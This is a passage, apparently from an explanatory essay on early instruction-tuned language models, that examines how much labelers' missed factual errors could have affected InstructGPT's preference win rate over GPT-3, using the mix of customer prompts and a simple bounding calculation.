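OpenAI could reply that correctness was a small part of what its customers wanted. Nearly half of their prompts asked for open-ended writing, and about another quarter asked for ideas, rewrites or conversation. A product description has no single correct answer, so which of two descriptions readers prefer is close to the only possible evidence of quality.

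The mix of prompts also limits how much missed errors could have changed the result. Questions, summaries, classification and extraction, where a grader could mark an answer right or wrong, made up 24.6% of the customer prompts in the ranking data. Suppose the test had the same mix, and that the small InstructGPT won a share w of comparisons with the 175B GPT-3 on every kind of prompt. Even if GPT-3 had deserved to win every comparison on those four uses, the small model's win rate would still have been:

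$$w' = (1 - 0.246)\,w$$

The published figures suggest that w was somewhere between 70% and 85%. At 78%, the corrected win rate would be about 59%, and at 70% it would be about 53%. Missed errors on factual tasks probably couldn't have reversed the result by themselves. The calculation favors GPT-3 by giving it every such comparison, since it surely didn't deserve to win them all. But the calculation also leaves out false claims in open-ended writing, such as an invented feature in a product description or bad advice in a letter.

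The labelers were also looking for errors, and OpenAI told them to put truthfulness before helpfulness in most cases. Few crowdworkers in later studies had to do this. On tasks such as summarization, the labelers found made-up information about half as often in the outputs of the three InstructGPT sizes as in GPT-3's. They may have missed some made-up claims that were well written, but most test prompts were short, so checking an answer against the supplied text took far less time than checking one against a 5,000-token story.

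The strongest part of the reply is that a model's ability helps users only if the model does what they ask. The 175B GPT-3 was better than the 1.3B InstructGPT at reading comprehension, translation and choosing a sensible ending to a scene. Those abilities didn't help a customer who asked it for a short story and got back three more writing assignments. Still, someone with the time to write a good prompt, or with a task like translation that examples can make clear, had reason to choose GPT-3 despite the labelers' preference.
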